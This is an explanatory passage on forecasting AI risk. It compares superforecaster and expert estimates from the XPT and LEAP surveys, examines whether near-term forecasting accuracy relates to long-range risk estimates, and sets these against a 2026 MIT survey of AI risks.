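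Small differences in wording matter too. Hadshar reports that superforecasters who answered a survey after the XPT raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, but the survey asked about human extinction without naming a cause. Some of the increase may therefore reflect the risk of nuclear war and pandemics.

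### Near-term accuracy and estimates of AI risk

The XPT's organisers hoped to learn whether people who forecast the next few years well also tended to agree about 2100, since their agreement would be some evidence about long-term risks. When 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of those risks. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, for AI or any other risk.

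With 169 people, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.08, so the study could detect a correlation of roughly 0.15 or more. But luck strongly affects scores on 38 related questions, which weakens any correlation with them. If only 30% of the variation in scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.14. A strong link is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one in either direction is still possible.

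The near-term questions may also have been unable to show which side forecast better, because results for 2024 can't favour either side when both made the same forecasts for that year. The tournament's report, quoted in the discussion of its announcement, describes surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least concerned about AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they won't soon be proved wrong. They found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This pattern could also be reasonable, because someone who expects little danger until AI passes some threshold, and a great deal afterwards, should make ordinary short-range forecasts.

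On the AI questions alone, the experts, who were the more worried group, did better because they gave more probability to the fast progress that occurred. That favours their view of how quickly AI improves, but not necessarily their view of what it will do. The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, including the one on Bostrom, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

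### What LEAP's questions have shown by late 2026

LEAP's catastrophe questions are all still open, but one of its capability questions is nearly settled. The eighth survey asked for the longest software task, as measured by METR, that any AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR's estimate for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the public's median. Later, stronger models make the other two medians look low as well.

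A question about AI risk policy shows how an indicator can miss the event it was meant to detect. The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. A forecaster who had expected governments to step in soon was right about their willingness to act but got no credit for the order.

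### Whether the estimates are usable

Karger argues for publishing such estimates because policymakers already rely on them. A legislator who holds a hearing on AI and biological weapons has assumed that the risk is large enough to matter, usually without giving a number. Published forecasts let others say how far they disagree and why, and let researchers track how opinion changes. Economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation and growth in this way since the 1960s. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) adds that even modest gains in foresight over one to five years could save a great many lives.

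Researchers already use the XPT's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of science against the danger of engineered pandemics, treats them as the gold standard for biological catastrophes. It also warns that they may be wrong and that the two groups disagreed substantially.

The opposing view is that nobody has shown that skill at short-range forecasting extends to unprecedented events. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within a couple of years, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge limits on what skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events. Experts' knowledge of AI isn't enough reason to trust their forecasts instead, because the experts who took part were unusual. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism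 movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A commenter on the XPT announcement puts the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts' medians also depend on who stayed.

The choice of panel and definition can change a risk estimate as much as any real change in risk. In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reported that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. At almost the same time, LEAP's experts gave answers that implied about a 16% chance, by 2031, of a single event that killed 50 people or cost $100 billion.

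The definitions explain part of this difference. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the MIT panel counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as catastrophic. The 18 risks also overlap, which lowers the 85%. Even so, a minister would get a very different idea of the next five years depending on which of the two surveys they read.

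A forecaster's comparison of two risks is probably more dependable than the absolute estimates, because a habit of giving high or low figures affects both. XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent the various disasters. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, although their median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 differed by a factor of eight.
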